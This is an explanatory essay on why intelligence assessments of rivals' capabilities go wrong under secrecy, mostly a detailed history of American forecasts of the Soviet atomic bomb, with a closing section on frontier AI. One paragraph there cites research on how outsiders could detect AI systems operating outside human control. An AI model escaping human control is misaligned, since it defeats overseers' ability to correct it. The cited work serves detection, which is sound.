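# Why assessments of rivals' capabilities go wrong under secrecy, from the Soviet atomic bomb to frontier AI

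## What a capability assessment is and how secrecy distorts it

A capability assessment is a judgment of what a rival can do now, or will be able to do by a given date. Governments assess other states' missiles, bombs and pathogens, and companies assess their competitors' products. Rivals usually have reasons to hide their capabilities, so assessors work from fragmentary evidence, such as a photograph of a building site, an intercepted message or an odd purchase of equipment. Richard Betts, an American political scientist who has studied intelligence failure since the 1970s, compared the work to Kriegspiel, a variant of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces or moves. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), a notice of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, quotes the comparison.

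People who assess rivals under secrecy both underestimate and overestimate them, and either error can be serious. A government that underestimates a rival loses time it needed to prepare, while one that overestimates a rival may arm against a threat that does not exist, or go to war over it. In *Book Review Roundtable*, where Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss Vince Houghton's history of early American atomic intelligence, Joshua Rovner notes that which error is worse depends on the case. During the Second World War, a false alarm about a German atomic bomb would have done the Allies little harm, but failing to detect a real one would have done a great deal. In 2003, false alarms about Iraq helped bring about an invasion.

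### From evidence to decision

An assessment has four steps: collecting evidence, combining it, judging what it means, and delivering the judgment to someone who decides.

Collectors draw on spies, satellites, intercepted messages and published documents. Silence can count as evidence too. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models the warnings before Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In the model, the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread.

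Combining means comparing different kinds of evidence, such as a photograph and a purchase order, and checking whether reports that agree come from separate sources. Judging means drawing a conclusion about the rival from that evidence, ideally with a date and a probability. The most formal version is a national estimate, a judgment made on behalf of all of a country's intelligence agencies.

Delivery is harder than it sounds, because policymakers have little time to read. Betts recalled in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that even when he served briefly as a junior staff member of the National Security Council, the US president's forum for foreign and military policy, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work, and a president has less time still. He also warned in the article against taking the sequence too literally, since analysis and decision interact.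 A leader's questions influence what collectors look for, and a leader's known views can influence the judgment. The four steps are a way of locating an error, and agencies do not follow them in strict order.

Capability is separate from intention, which is what the rival means to do. The two call for different evidence and change at different speeds. India's nuclear programme shows the difference. A 1979 essay by Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), traces how India built a research reactor and a plutonium separation plant as parts of an ambitious plan for electric power. India meant to stock the plutonium for a later generation of power reactors. After its war with China and the first Chinese bomb test, Indian officials began to consider using the plutonium in what they called peaceful nuclear explosives,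 and by then they needed very little additional effort to make them. An assessor who looked only at India's intentions might have correctly concluded that it wanted electricity and still missed how close it was to a bomb.

### Two directions of error and four modes of failure

An underestimate is a judgment that a rival is weaker or slower than it is, and an overestimate is a judgment that it is stronger or faster. The two terms are easily confused in forecasts. If an agency predicts that a rival will have a weapon in 1953 and the rival tests one in 1949, writers on forecasts often call the error an "overestimate", because the agency overestimated the time the rival would need. From here on, both terms refer to capability, so a predicted date that proves too late is an underestimate and one that proves too early is an overestimate.

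Even specialists can confuse overestimates with underestimates. In the volume that Zarate and Sokolski edited, Richard Perle, a former US defence official, comments on Albert Wohlstetter's audit of American predictions about Soviet nuclear forces. Perle first reports the conventional view that the United States had overestimated those forces. Further down the same page, he describes the conventional view as a belief in chronic underestimates and says the audit showed the opposite. In the next sentence he writes of people who grudgingly admitted to a history of underestimates, which makes sense only if the conventional view was that the United States had overestimated.

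Four failure modes recur in the history of these assessments, and each belongs mainly to one step.

Too few analysts means too few people who can recognise and interpret the evidence. This first harms collection, because a collector who does not know what a uranium plant looks like will not know to photograph one. Jackson and colleagues quote the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who hunted for the German bomb programme: "a Mata Hari with a Ph.D. in physics is rare". Rovner and Nancy Gallagher, two of the contributors, blame much of the American failure to foresee the Soviet atomic test of 1949 on the exclusion of scientists from government work after the war.

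Information fragmentation occurs when the relevant evidence exists, but the people or bodies that hold it do not combine it. The economist Thomas Schelling described something like this in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He listed contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the sources of surprise.

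Analysts underestimate a rival at the judging step, when they have the evidence but read too little into it. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article since declassified by the CIA, Northridge examines two common causes, national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Analysts also overestimate rivals at this step, often because they are understandably afraid of missing a real threat.

Assessments can fail at delivery when analysts have poor access to decision-makers. Sometimes the judgment never reaches leaders, but more often, according to Betts, they hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. *Analysis, War, and Decision* gives an example in a footnote. In May 1973 the Israeli command rated an Arab attack more likely than it would in October, and no attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility because of the false alarm and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the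 intelligence officers. In October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

### What secrecy adds

All of this could happen even if the rivals hid nothing. Secrecy makes each step harder, partly because of the rival's actions and partly because of the assessor's own.

A rival can distort an assessment through denial, which hides true evidence from the observer, and deception, which supplies false evidence. Japan's radio silence in 1941 was denial. Denial tends to produce underestimates because the observer sees less than there is, though an observer who knows that something is hidden may imagine the worst. Deception can push the estimate either way, because a weak rival may want to look strong.

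Compartmentation is the rule that secret information goes only to people the authorities judge to need it, even within their own government. It limits what any one spy or careless official can give away, but it also fragments information by design and excludes people who could have helped. This dilemma is worse for scientific questions, because asking one can reveal secret information. An officer who asks a foreign physicist about heavy water, for example, reveals that someone is interested in it.

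Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will follow the same path as oneself, at the same pace and cost. When secrecy leaves gaps in the evidence, the assessor's own experience is the most readily available substitute. Mirror-imaging also affects judgments of a rival's intentions. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that American planners in 1941 had trouble believing Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

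### Three clues, three desks

Invented numbers show how much fragmentation alone can cost. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that a rival is running a secret weapons programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three clues exist: a large order of special steel, a group of physicists who have stopped publishing, and a new power line into an empty valley. Each clue is three times as likely to turn up if the programme exists as if it does not, and the clues are independent of one another. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each clue multiplies the odds by three. (It multiplies the odds and not the probability; tripling 10% three times would give 270%.)

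| Clues the analyst sees | Odds that the programme exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |

If the three clues are held by three agencies that do not share them, each agency's analyst reaches 25% and reports that a programme is unlikely. None of the analysts has made a mistake. A director who averages their reports also gets 25%, and one who takes a vote gets a unanimous no. Only someone who sees all three clues, rather than just the conclusions, can reach 75%.

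The calculation can also produce an overestimate. If all three clues come from a single defector, they should count as one. The right answer is then 25%, and an analyst who multiplied three times will have gone too high. This is why Blum and Paté-Cornell's model allows for correlated signals as well as independent ones, and why checking sources is part of combining clues.

### Signals and noise

The example makes the analyst's job look easier than it is, because somebody has already picked the three clues out of everything else on the desk. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the most influential study of a surprise attack, is about that sorting. Wohlstetter worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. She had finished the book five years earlier, but the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, barred its publication. The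 book rested entirely on public documents, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

She was puzzled by how much evidence the Americans had. They could read top-secret Japanese codes and could usually predict what Japan's diplomats would do. Her answer distinguishes signals, the evidence that points to what a rival is really doing, from noise, the mass of surrounding evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. In the sentences that Zarate and Sokolski quote, she concludes that the Americans had the relevant materials, and that the trouble was "a plethora of irrelevant ones." Some intelligence in 1941 pointed to Siberia as the target, and some to the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had also lowered everyone's guard.

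She also warned about hindsight. In December 1941, the messages that later readers took for unmistakable warnings of an air attack on Hawaii were ambiguous, and a few were inconsistent with such an attack. There was also good evidence for all the wrong interpretations.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, US analysts were scattered among the armed services. Bringing them together would have put more signals on one desk, but also more noise. Pooling intelligence helps only if somebody has the time and knowledge to sort through it, so it does little for an agency that is also short of analysts. Foreseeing an attack differs from measuring a capability, partly because analysts may have years to detect a weapons programme but only days to detect a fleet at sea. Still, noise similarly makes a secret laboratory hard to pick out from ordinary ones.

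### Why some failure is unavoidable

Betts took the argument further in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. He gave three obstacles to certainty: the evidence is ambiguous, the people who interpret it are ambivalent, and reforms meant to prevent a repeat of the last failure fade. He held that reorganising agencies cannot prevent strategic failures, and that the major ones came mainly from leaders' psychology and secondarily from analysts' failures to detect relevant data.

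He then went through the usual remedies, which include assuming the worst case, appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies, and rewarding or punishing analysts by results. He argued that each either takes time that leaders do not have or creates a new problem while solving an old one. Two crises in his notes show that a rule telling leaders whether to trust raw reports or finished analysis would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, decision-makers contributed to the failure by following the latest raw reports over refined analysis. In the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the failure was largely the opposite, because officials disregarded raw warnings that contradicted the finished analysis.

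Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from this work the paradox that intelligence failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the intelligence system before a major one. The claim about signals seems safer for surprise attacks than for secret science, where there is sometimes very little information to find. When Timothy McDonnell, in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, compared American intelligence on the German and Soviet bomb programmes, he found that access to the relevant information explained much of the difference in results. This finding is consistent with Betts's view of the limits of reorganisation, but it puts more weight on collection than Betts did.

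The fact that some failures are inevitable does not excuse any particular one. Betts claims that the rate of error cannot reach zero, but it could still fall. Whether it has fallen is hard to measure, because an attacker who loses surprise may call off the attack, making a correct warning look false. In his 2007 book, as CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence* summarises it, Betts asks policymakers to accept that an occasional unambiguous disaster will happen, while successes stay hard to measure. Many still expect better. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College's press, describes military planners who argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an unambiguous warning of war, and ended further apart than they began.

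### Why frontier AI raises the same problem

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, so most of the evidence about their capabilities sits inside competing firms that have commercial reasons to keep it secret. A company can also train a model and use it internally for months without releasing it. Outsiders cannot test such a model, and they may learn what a laboratory can do only when it publishes, as many Americans did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Models are also harder to observe than missiles because they are software. A satellite can photograph a missile's silo and test range, but its pictures of a data centre do not show which model runs inside or how good it is.

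In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of how outsiders could detect AI systems that operate outside human control. They found that many of the most informative traces, such as internal logs, are proprietary or closed. They also found that the cloud providers and software vendors that can see the traces are not the bodies now watching for safety risks.

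Bollinger and colleagues' best example of what public evidence can reveal is the exposure of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, in March 2026. Its existence, its capabilities and the company's internal risk assessment all became known weeks before any announcement. They consider this a success for basic open-source methods, and in a sense it was, but the methods worked because Anthropic had left the material in an unsecured data cache, and assessors cannot rely on other companies doing the same.

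## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. American intelligence had judged mid-1953 the most probable date. The CIA has since released many of its estimates, along with the recollections of an analyst who worked on them, so readers can trace the mistake almost month by month.

Forecasting the Soviet atomic bomb was relatively easy. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Americans had only one rival and one technology to assess, and already knew how to build the bomb. But nearly all of their forecasts were wrong, most of them in the same direction.

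### The official estimates

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) produced the CIA's analysis until late 1950. It had begun work in 1946 under the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group. ORE collated what the armed services and the State Department sent it and issued judgments on behalf of them all, which was meant to prevent another Pearl Harbor. A Nuclear Energy Group in its Scientific Branch followed work on the Soviet bomb. Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced the predictions about the bomb through the files. William Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents for the National Security Archive, published an interagency estimate from July 1949.

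| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 13 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets had only one way of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

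Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. In 1946 ORE gave only a four-year range. After nearly three more years of work, its best guess was at the late end of that range. The Soviets tested a bomb five days after ORE's last report.

The 1946 estimate filled one paragraph of a paper on Soviet weapons in general, and its drafters warned that such projections were educated guesswork. ORE expected the bomb to reach "the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. By Burr's account, the Soviets began producing bombs in quantity in 1953, so the estimate was quite good if taken literally. The later estimates cannot be defended this way, because they referred specifically to a first bomb or a first test.

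ORE took most of the blame, somewhat unfairly. By 1948 an interagency committee chaired by the CIA was agreeing the estimated dates, and the report of 24 August 1949 carries a serial number from the CIA's newer Office of Scientific Intelligence. The British made a similar mistake independently of ORE. Their Joint Intelligence Committee, reasoning mainly from the supply of uranium, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

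### What generals and physicists predicted

Outside the agencies, guesses ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, gave three different estimates in the autumn of 1945. In September he told War Department officials that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

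He had asked American industrialists for advice. In *(W)Archives*, Vince Houghton (2014) found records of their answers. G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, recalled that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had allowed "machinery to pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated that they would need ten years to build a plant to separate uranium by gas diffusion, including five for the delicate barriers alone.

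Houghton calls all of these men dismissive, and their tone was, but some of their estimates were good. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said in June 1945 that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. That implied a date of 1949 or 1950, and the Soviets did have plans, which their spies had obtained. Groves paid more attention to the men's scorn than to their estimates. In a June 1948 magazine article, he wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if the Americans had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered.

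Physicists generally expected the bomb sooner, because many of them had known the leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought they were capable. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered each candidate country's incentives, talent, industry and access to uranium, and estimated five years, or about 1951. Other physicists' estimates were much further off. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory where the first reactor ran, said in 1948 that it would take at least four more years and that 1970 would not surprise him. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote the same year that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time to come, which he admitted at his 1954 security hearing was "a bad guess."

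A few people overestimated the Soviets. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that they might need only two years to build a bomb. Within six months he had accepted the consensus estimate of no more than five years.

Gordin finds that the people with the most access to secrets tended to predict the latest dates for a Soviet bomb and to be the most wrong. One secret in particular may have misled Groves. He controlled the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium. This did hamper the Soviets, but it gave Groves a strong reason for confidence that most outside commentators knew nothing about. He also knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying on his project, but he seems not to have considered it in his forecasts.

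The pattern rests on about a dozen people, and their access to secrets is hard to separate from their professions. Groves, an engineer, believed the real secret of the bomb was industrial, while many physicists believed it was the physics. Bethe had access, having led the theorists at Los Alamos, and he still estimated five years. Gordin himself doubts that the physicists deserve much credit. The obstacles that slowed the Soviets most were the ones Groves had listed, such as scarce uranium and a ruined heavy industry, and the physicists estimated more accurately largely because they gave those obstacles less weight.

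Gordin also found that forecasters seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. Many could therefore honestly say "five years" while meaning different things, and their apparent agreement was reassuring. People gave the same estimate in 1945, 1947 and 1949. In 1948 the CIA named mid-1953 as the probable date, which was also five years away.

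### From missing evidence to a date

Many of ORE's nuclear analysts had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, and they hoped to follow Soviet physics through published papers, but Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in print when the war began. Oleg Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* describes how the Soviets built closed nuclear cities deep in forests from 1946 and left them off maps. According to Gordin, the Americans had no agents in the country, and when the CIA began parachuting in Soviet exiles in 1949, the Soviets immediately arrested nearly all of them and shot them.

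The analysts therefore worked backwards from what a bomb needs, starting with uranium. Uranium is needed both to obtain the rare explosive isotope, uranium-235, and to make the alternative, plutonium, in a reactor. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits in the Soviet Union. The best ore under Western control contained 50% uranium or more, while much Soviet ore contained 1 or 2%. By June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. They concluded that this limited supply would keep the programme small, and they expected Western export controls on laboratory equipment to slow it further.

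This was partly correct, since Soviet ore was poor. But the surveys were old, and before 1945 uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment and few people had looked hard for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of the future stockpile but did not change its estimated date for the first bomb.

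Estimates of how many bombs would follow the first also relied on the ceiling. In a memorandum with the CIA director's estimate of 1 July attached, R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, based his projection of the Soviet stockpile for 1957 on 2,500 tons of uranium metal. He did expect the Soviets to run their reactors differently from the Americans. Because they were short of uranium, he thought they would accept more risk and extract twice as much plutonium from each ton as the United States had done so far.

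The analysts based their timetable on the American project, the only one that had yet produced a bomb. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942 and the first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, 31 and a half months later. On 1 June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviets had, at best, a very small pilot reactor. They wrote that, at the American pace, the Soviets could not have a single bomb before January 1950. The arithmetic is sound, but they called this the worst case and expected shortages to delay the bomb by years. Steury thinks their faith in Western controls probably explains why the estimates drifted towards 1953.

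He also concludes that American experience gave no valid timeline for the Soviets, but the dates suggest that it did. The first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding the American interval of 31 and a half months gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. The analysts had a nearly perfect template, but they counted from a date at least five months too late and assumed the Soviets would be slower than the Americans. Some of the fit must be luck, because Soviet advantages and handicaps happened to cancel out. But it was also partly the result of policy. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the atomic spies, Stalin had decided to copy the American route as closely as he could because he thought it the fastest and most reliable.

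Houghton calls Groves's forecast a classic case of mirror-imaging. The criticism is fair, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would need everything American industry had supplied. Mirror-imaging fits the CIA's error less well, since an analyst who simply assumed that the Soviet programme would match the American one would have been almost right.

The analysts underestimated three Soviet advantages. One was espionage. ORE believed until at least July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Two spies had separately given them the design of the American plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains why the stolen design also weakened the uranium ceiling. The simplest kind of bomb needs a large amount of uranium-235, which would have been slow and costly to separate from poor ore. The same ore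 was good enough for making plutonium, and the design showed how to detonate it. Burr writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

German scientists were another Soviet advantage, and the analysts knew a good deal about them. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967), by Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the CIA's early nuclear analysts, describes how American and British intelligence followed them through intercepted letters and a few defectors. Germany's wartime programme had fallen just short of a working reactor, but its people knew how to make uranium metal. By the end of 1945 the Soviets had gathered well over 100 German technicians for atomic work. The analysts judged that the Soviet shortage of rich ore offset whatever the Germans or the spies could contribute.

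They also misjudged what Stalin could do with a poor economy, which Gordin considers the decisive omission. Groves looked at Soviet industry and concluded that it could never compete under normal conditions. But Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe, search Central Asia for uranium and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, all without having to fear unrest.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

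The analysts had one very good source of evidence against the ceiling, a chemical works in East Germany. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973) gives an insider's account.

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld came forward in Berlin and said the plant had just begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. He believed, wrongly, that the calcium slowed something down in atomic processes. The Americans knew that a Berlin firm had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal for the German programme. The firm's research chief, Nikolaus Riehl, was now in the Soviet Union with his team.

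By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and raised the figure. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled for purity. The Americans then looked at who else might use so much. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of much less pure calcium for radio tubes, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes, so the Soviets were ordering at least 70 times as much as American civilian industry used. Steury gives the three to five tons as total American output, but Lowenhaupt's account implies a higher total, because Union Carbide was selling most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American programme. The British made their own survey of civilian uses to be sure that the lead was not false.

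The purity of the material from Bitterfeld showed that it was meant for atomic use. In a reactor, neutrons from one splitting atom split others, and tiny amounts of boron in the uranium absorb enough neutrons to stop the process. Frank Spedding, a metallurgist in Iowa who had worked on uranium since the early 1940s, supplied the American limits for each impurity. By late 1947 he had analysed samples from Bitterfeld and found that they met the American atomic standard.

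The analysts also knew where the calcium was going. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had flown in for a job interview, reported that Riehl was producing uranium metal in quantity at Elektrostal, a steel town 40 miles east of Moscow. Wagons of uranium ore were arriving there from Czechoslovakia. Then a source with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Thirty tons of calcium is enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal. The plants that Bitterfeld's engineers had designed for construction in the Soviet Union would support 50 to 60 tons a month.

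In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to indicate two large plutonium reactors. But they judged the estimated ore reserves too small for a project of that size and concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt later criticised them harshly, writing that it had not occurred to them that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and that the American estimate of Soviet uranium might be too low.

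The estimates based on calcium and on ore never agreed. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate was 850 tons probable and 1,320 tons possible. The analysts compromised by assuming a single reactor and treating any others as part of the margin of error.

### How far the evidence should have moved them

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the calcium order should have lowered the analysts' confidence in the uranium ceiling. Suppose they began 95% sure of the ceiling, or odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. Suppose also that such an order was ten times as likely if the ceiling was wrong as if it was right. That ratio seems reasonable, because at 60 tons a month the Soviets would have used up their estimated supply in under four years, and few governments would build an industry on that basis. Dividing the odds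 by ten gives 19 to 10, which lowers the analysts' confidence to about 66%.

At 66%, the ceiling is still more likely to be right than wrong, so an analyst could reasonably have kept believing in it. But it now has about a one in three chance of being wrong, and the estimate should have reflected that.

A further clue would have tipped the balance. The CIA's finding of July 1948 that Soviet reserves were larger than supposed came from geologists and field reports, so it was largely independent of Bitterfeld. Suppose that it was three times as likely if the ceiling was wrong. (The calcium samples and shipping papers do not count as extra clues, because they confirm the same order.)

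| Confidence in the ceiling at the start | After the calcium | After the new geology as well |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 39% |
| 99% | 91% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The bottom row is probably closest to how the analysts behaved. Even good evidence barely changes the mind of someone who starts out 99.9% sure, and each new contradiction looks to them like a problem with the evidence.

Dropping the ceiling would have improved the estimates of how large the Soviet programme would become, but it might not have corrected the estimated date of the first bomb. In mid-1949 analysts reckoned that two large reactors would need about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year to run, more than the 514 tons of oxide credited to the Soviets in 1947 could supply. But a first bomb needs only one reactor, and on the same figures that oxide was enough to load one and run it for about a year. The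 first Soviet plutonium reactor also turned out to be fairly small, at 100 megawatts. Lowenhaupt thought the estimates of quantity "weren't too bad". By his account the earliest date depended on when the pilot reactor had started, and analysts generally felt that it had started in mid- to late 1947.

In November 1946 the Soviets sent the Bitterfeld plant purity limits worked out from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with realistic ones. The change was a clue that they had a working reactor. Soviet physicists had started it at Christmas and now knew how much impurity it could tolerate. The analysts guessed instead that the physicists had been experimenting with a partial mock-up.

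The analysts also failed to work out what kind of reactor the Soviets were building. Graphite reactors need purer uranium than heavy-water reactors do, and the Bitterfeld specifications were strict enough for graphite. But the Americans had used equally pure uranium in both kinds, so the analysts ruled out neither. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* adds that the CIA knew of large-scale Soviet heavy-water production but did not know that the Soviets had chosen graphite for speed.

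### An office with other concerns

ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. The only coordinated judgment on the programme was the paragraph of October 1946. ORE concentrated on Soviet intentions, the Berlin blockade and the chance of a communist election victory in Italy. Its memoranda on the bomb gave a wrong estimate, but they reached the president and members of Congress, so access was not the main difficulty in this case.

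Very few people in American intelligence studied the Soviet atomic program. Lowenhaupt names four, himself included, as the scientific side of the intelligence section that moved from the Manhattan Project to the Central Intelligence Group in early 1947. The other staff were career engineers or trained investigators.

Agencies and allies also shared information poorly. Early in 1949 the Dulles-Jackson-Correa Committee, which was investigating ORE, criticised poor coordination in scientific intelligence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 limited what the Americans could share with the British. Union Carbide gave the CIA its calcium data on condition that the CIA kept them from the Atomic Energy Commission, its best customer. The British wanted Bitterfeld to themselves, and the Americans eventually agreed only to try not to use the same sources.

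ORE had also become isolated from the people it served. Steury blames this partly on its repeated insistence that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West, a judgment that was unpopular at the time but that later research has supported. The isolation was most embarrassing in September 1949. A State Department note published by the National Security Archive (1949) records that on the afternoon of 19 September, George Kennan, the department's head of planning, told his staff about the Soviet explosion. The next day ORE issued a paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

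### Competing explanations

Lowenhaupt, who was there, calls the failure hubris. The report of June 1947 supports him, since the analysts dismissed the calcium evidence on the basis of their ore estimate, which they never tested against it. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, reached much the same view. In a memorandum of 29 September 1949, he told the director that conventional intelligence had been an "almost total failure", specifying that he meant estimates of Soviet uranium based entirely on geological reasoning.

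Lowenhaupt's account casts doubt on Steury's suggestion that analysts trained in science distrusted information from spies. He and his colleagues interviewed refugees and read stolen shipping papers, and they believed what they learned. In 1948 British and American officers trusted the Bitterfeld evidence enough to plan to contaminate the calcium with a special form of boron, which would have spoiled the uranium made with it. The plan lapsed because distillation at the plant stopped for a year and the British agent there lost his nerve.

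Burr, like Steury, emphasises inattention and writes that ORE failed to consider what the CIA's clandestine service had collected. That is true of ORE's general analysts, whose paper of 20 September shows how little they were following the subject. But the nuclear specialists considered the evidence at length and explained it away. Inattention higher up may still have mattered, because anybody writing a full estimate devoted to the bomb would have had to defend the ore figures against the calcium figures.

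Other explanations concern control of the intelligence effort. Houghton argues in his book that the United States failed because it dismantled the centralised system Groves had run in wartime. The reviewers in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues disagree, and Nancy Gallagher almost reverses his argument. She argues that ideas became too tightly controlled even as the organisation loosened. In her account, Groves and his allies maintained the belief in slow Soviet progress because it supported their case for keeping the monopoly, and they pushed out scientists who disagreed. The CIA's estimates are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since ORE expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 while Groves was talking about the 1960s. He may have had more influence on the premises behind the estimates, above all the confidence that a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviets.

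Contempt for Soviet industry was widespread. When news of the Soviet test came, Truman wondered aloud how "those Asiatics" had managed it, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, at first refused to believe it. But contempt explains Groves's estimate of 20 years better than it explains the CIA's forecasts, because an analyst who thought the Soviets incapable would not have named mid-1950 as a possible date. A separate British organisation that relied on the same uranium premise also predicted too late a date, which suggests that the premise contributed more to the error than any one office's habits or prejudices.

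### Detection and reorganisation

The Americans learned of the test because a few officials had decided not to rely on the estimates. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* quotes Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wrote in April 1947 that monitoring the upper atmosphere might be the only way to learn of another country's test. Within a month the Central Intelligence Group concluded that a distant explosion could not yet be detected. That September General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job anyway, and by the spring of 1949 it had an interim network running. Lowenhaupt says that intelligence on German scientists helped encourage the air force to start its watch two years before anyone expected a test.

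On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch dust, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. Atomic Archive's *Report of Surveillance* reproduces an early American assessment that listed possible causes other than a bomb, including a volcano, gases from Hanford and an accident at a Soviet atomic plant.

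The air force sent up more planes. It also warned the British that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and they flew missions to sample it. The navy, which had been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington to look for bomb debris, found some. Tracerlab, a private contractor, analysed the samples, and Los Alamos checked them independently and concluded that the debris was probably no more than a month old. The investigators established that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb, and dated the explosion to within a few days. Truman announced the news on 23 September. The Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the test secret, and probably had no idea that the Americans could detect it.

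Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October that the agency had been off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible for a Soviet bomb. The committee's chairman then read out the date the agency had thought most probable, which was almost four years after the test. One senator called the estimate a very bad misestimate.

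It is uncertain how much harm the error did. Burr lists the loss of the monopoly among the reasons for NSC 68, the policy paper of April 1950 that called for a huge military build-up. Timothy McDonnell, in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, points out that Truman had ordered a study of faster bomb production in July 1949, before the test, and that the study described the faster programme as a continuation of earlier plans. After the test, some assessments overestimated Soviet capabilities. In October 1949 air force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, but even at the end of 1951 they had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

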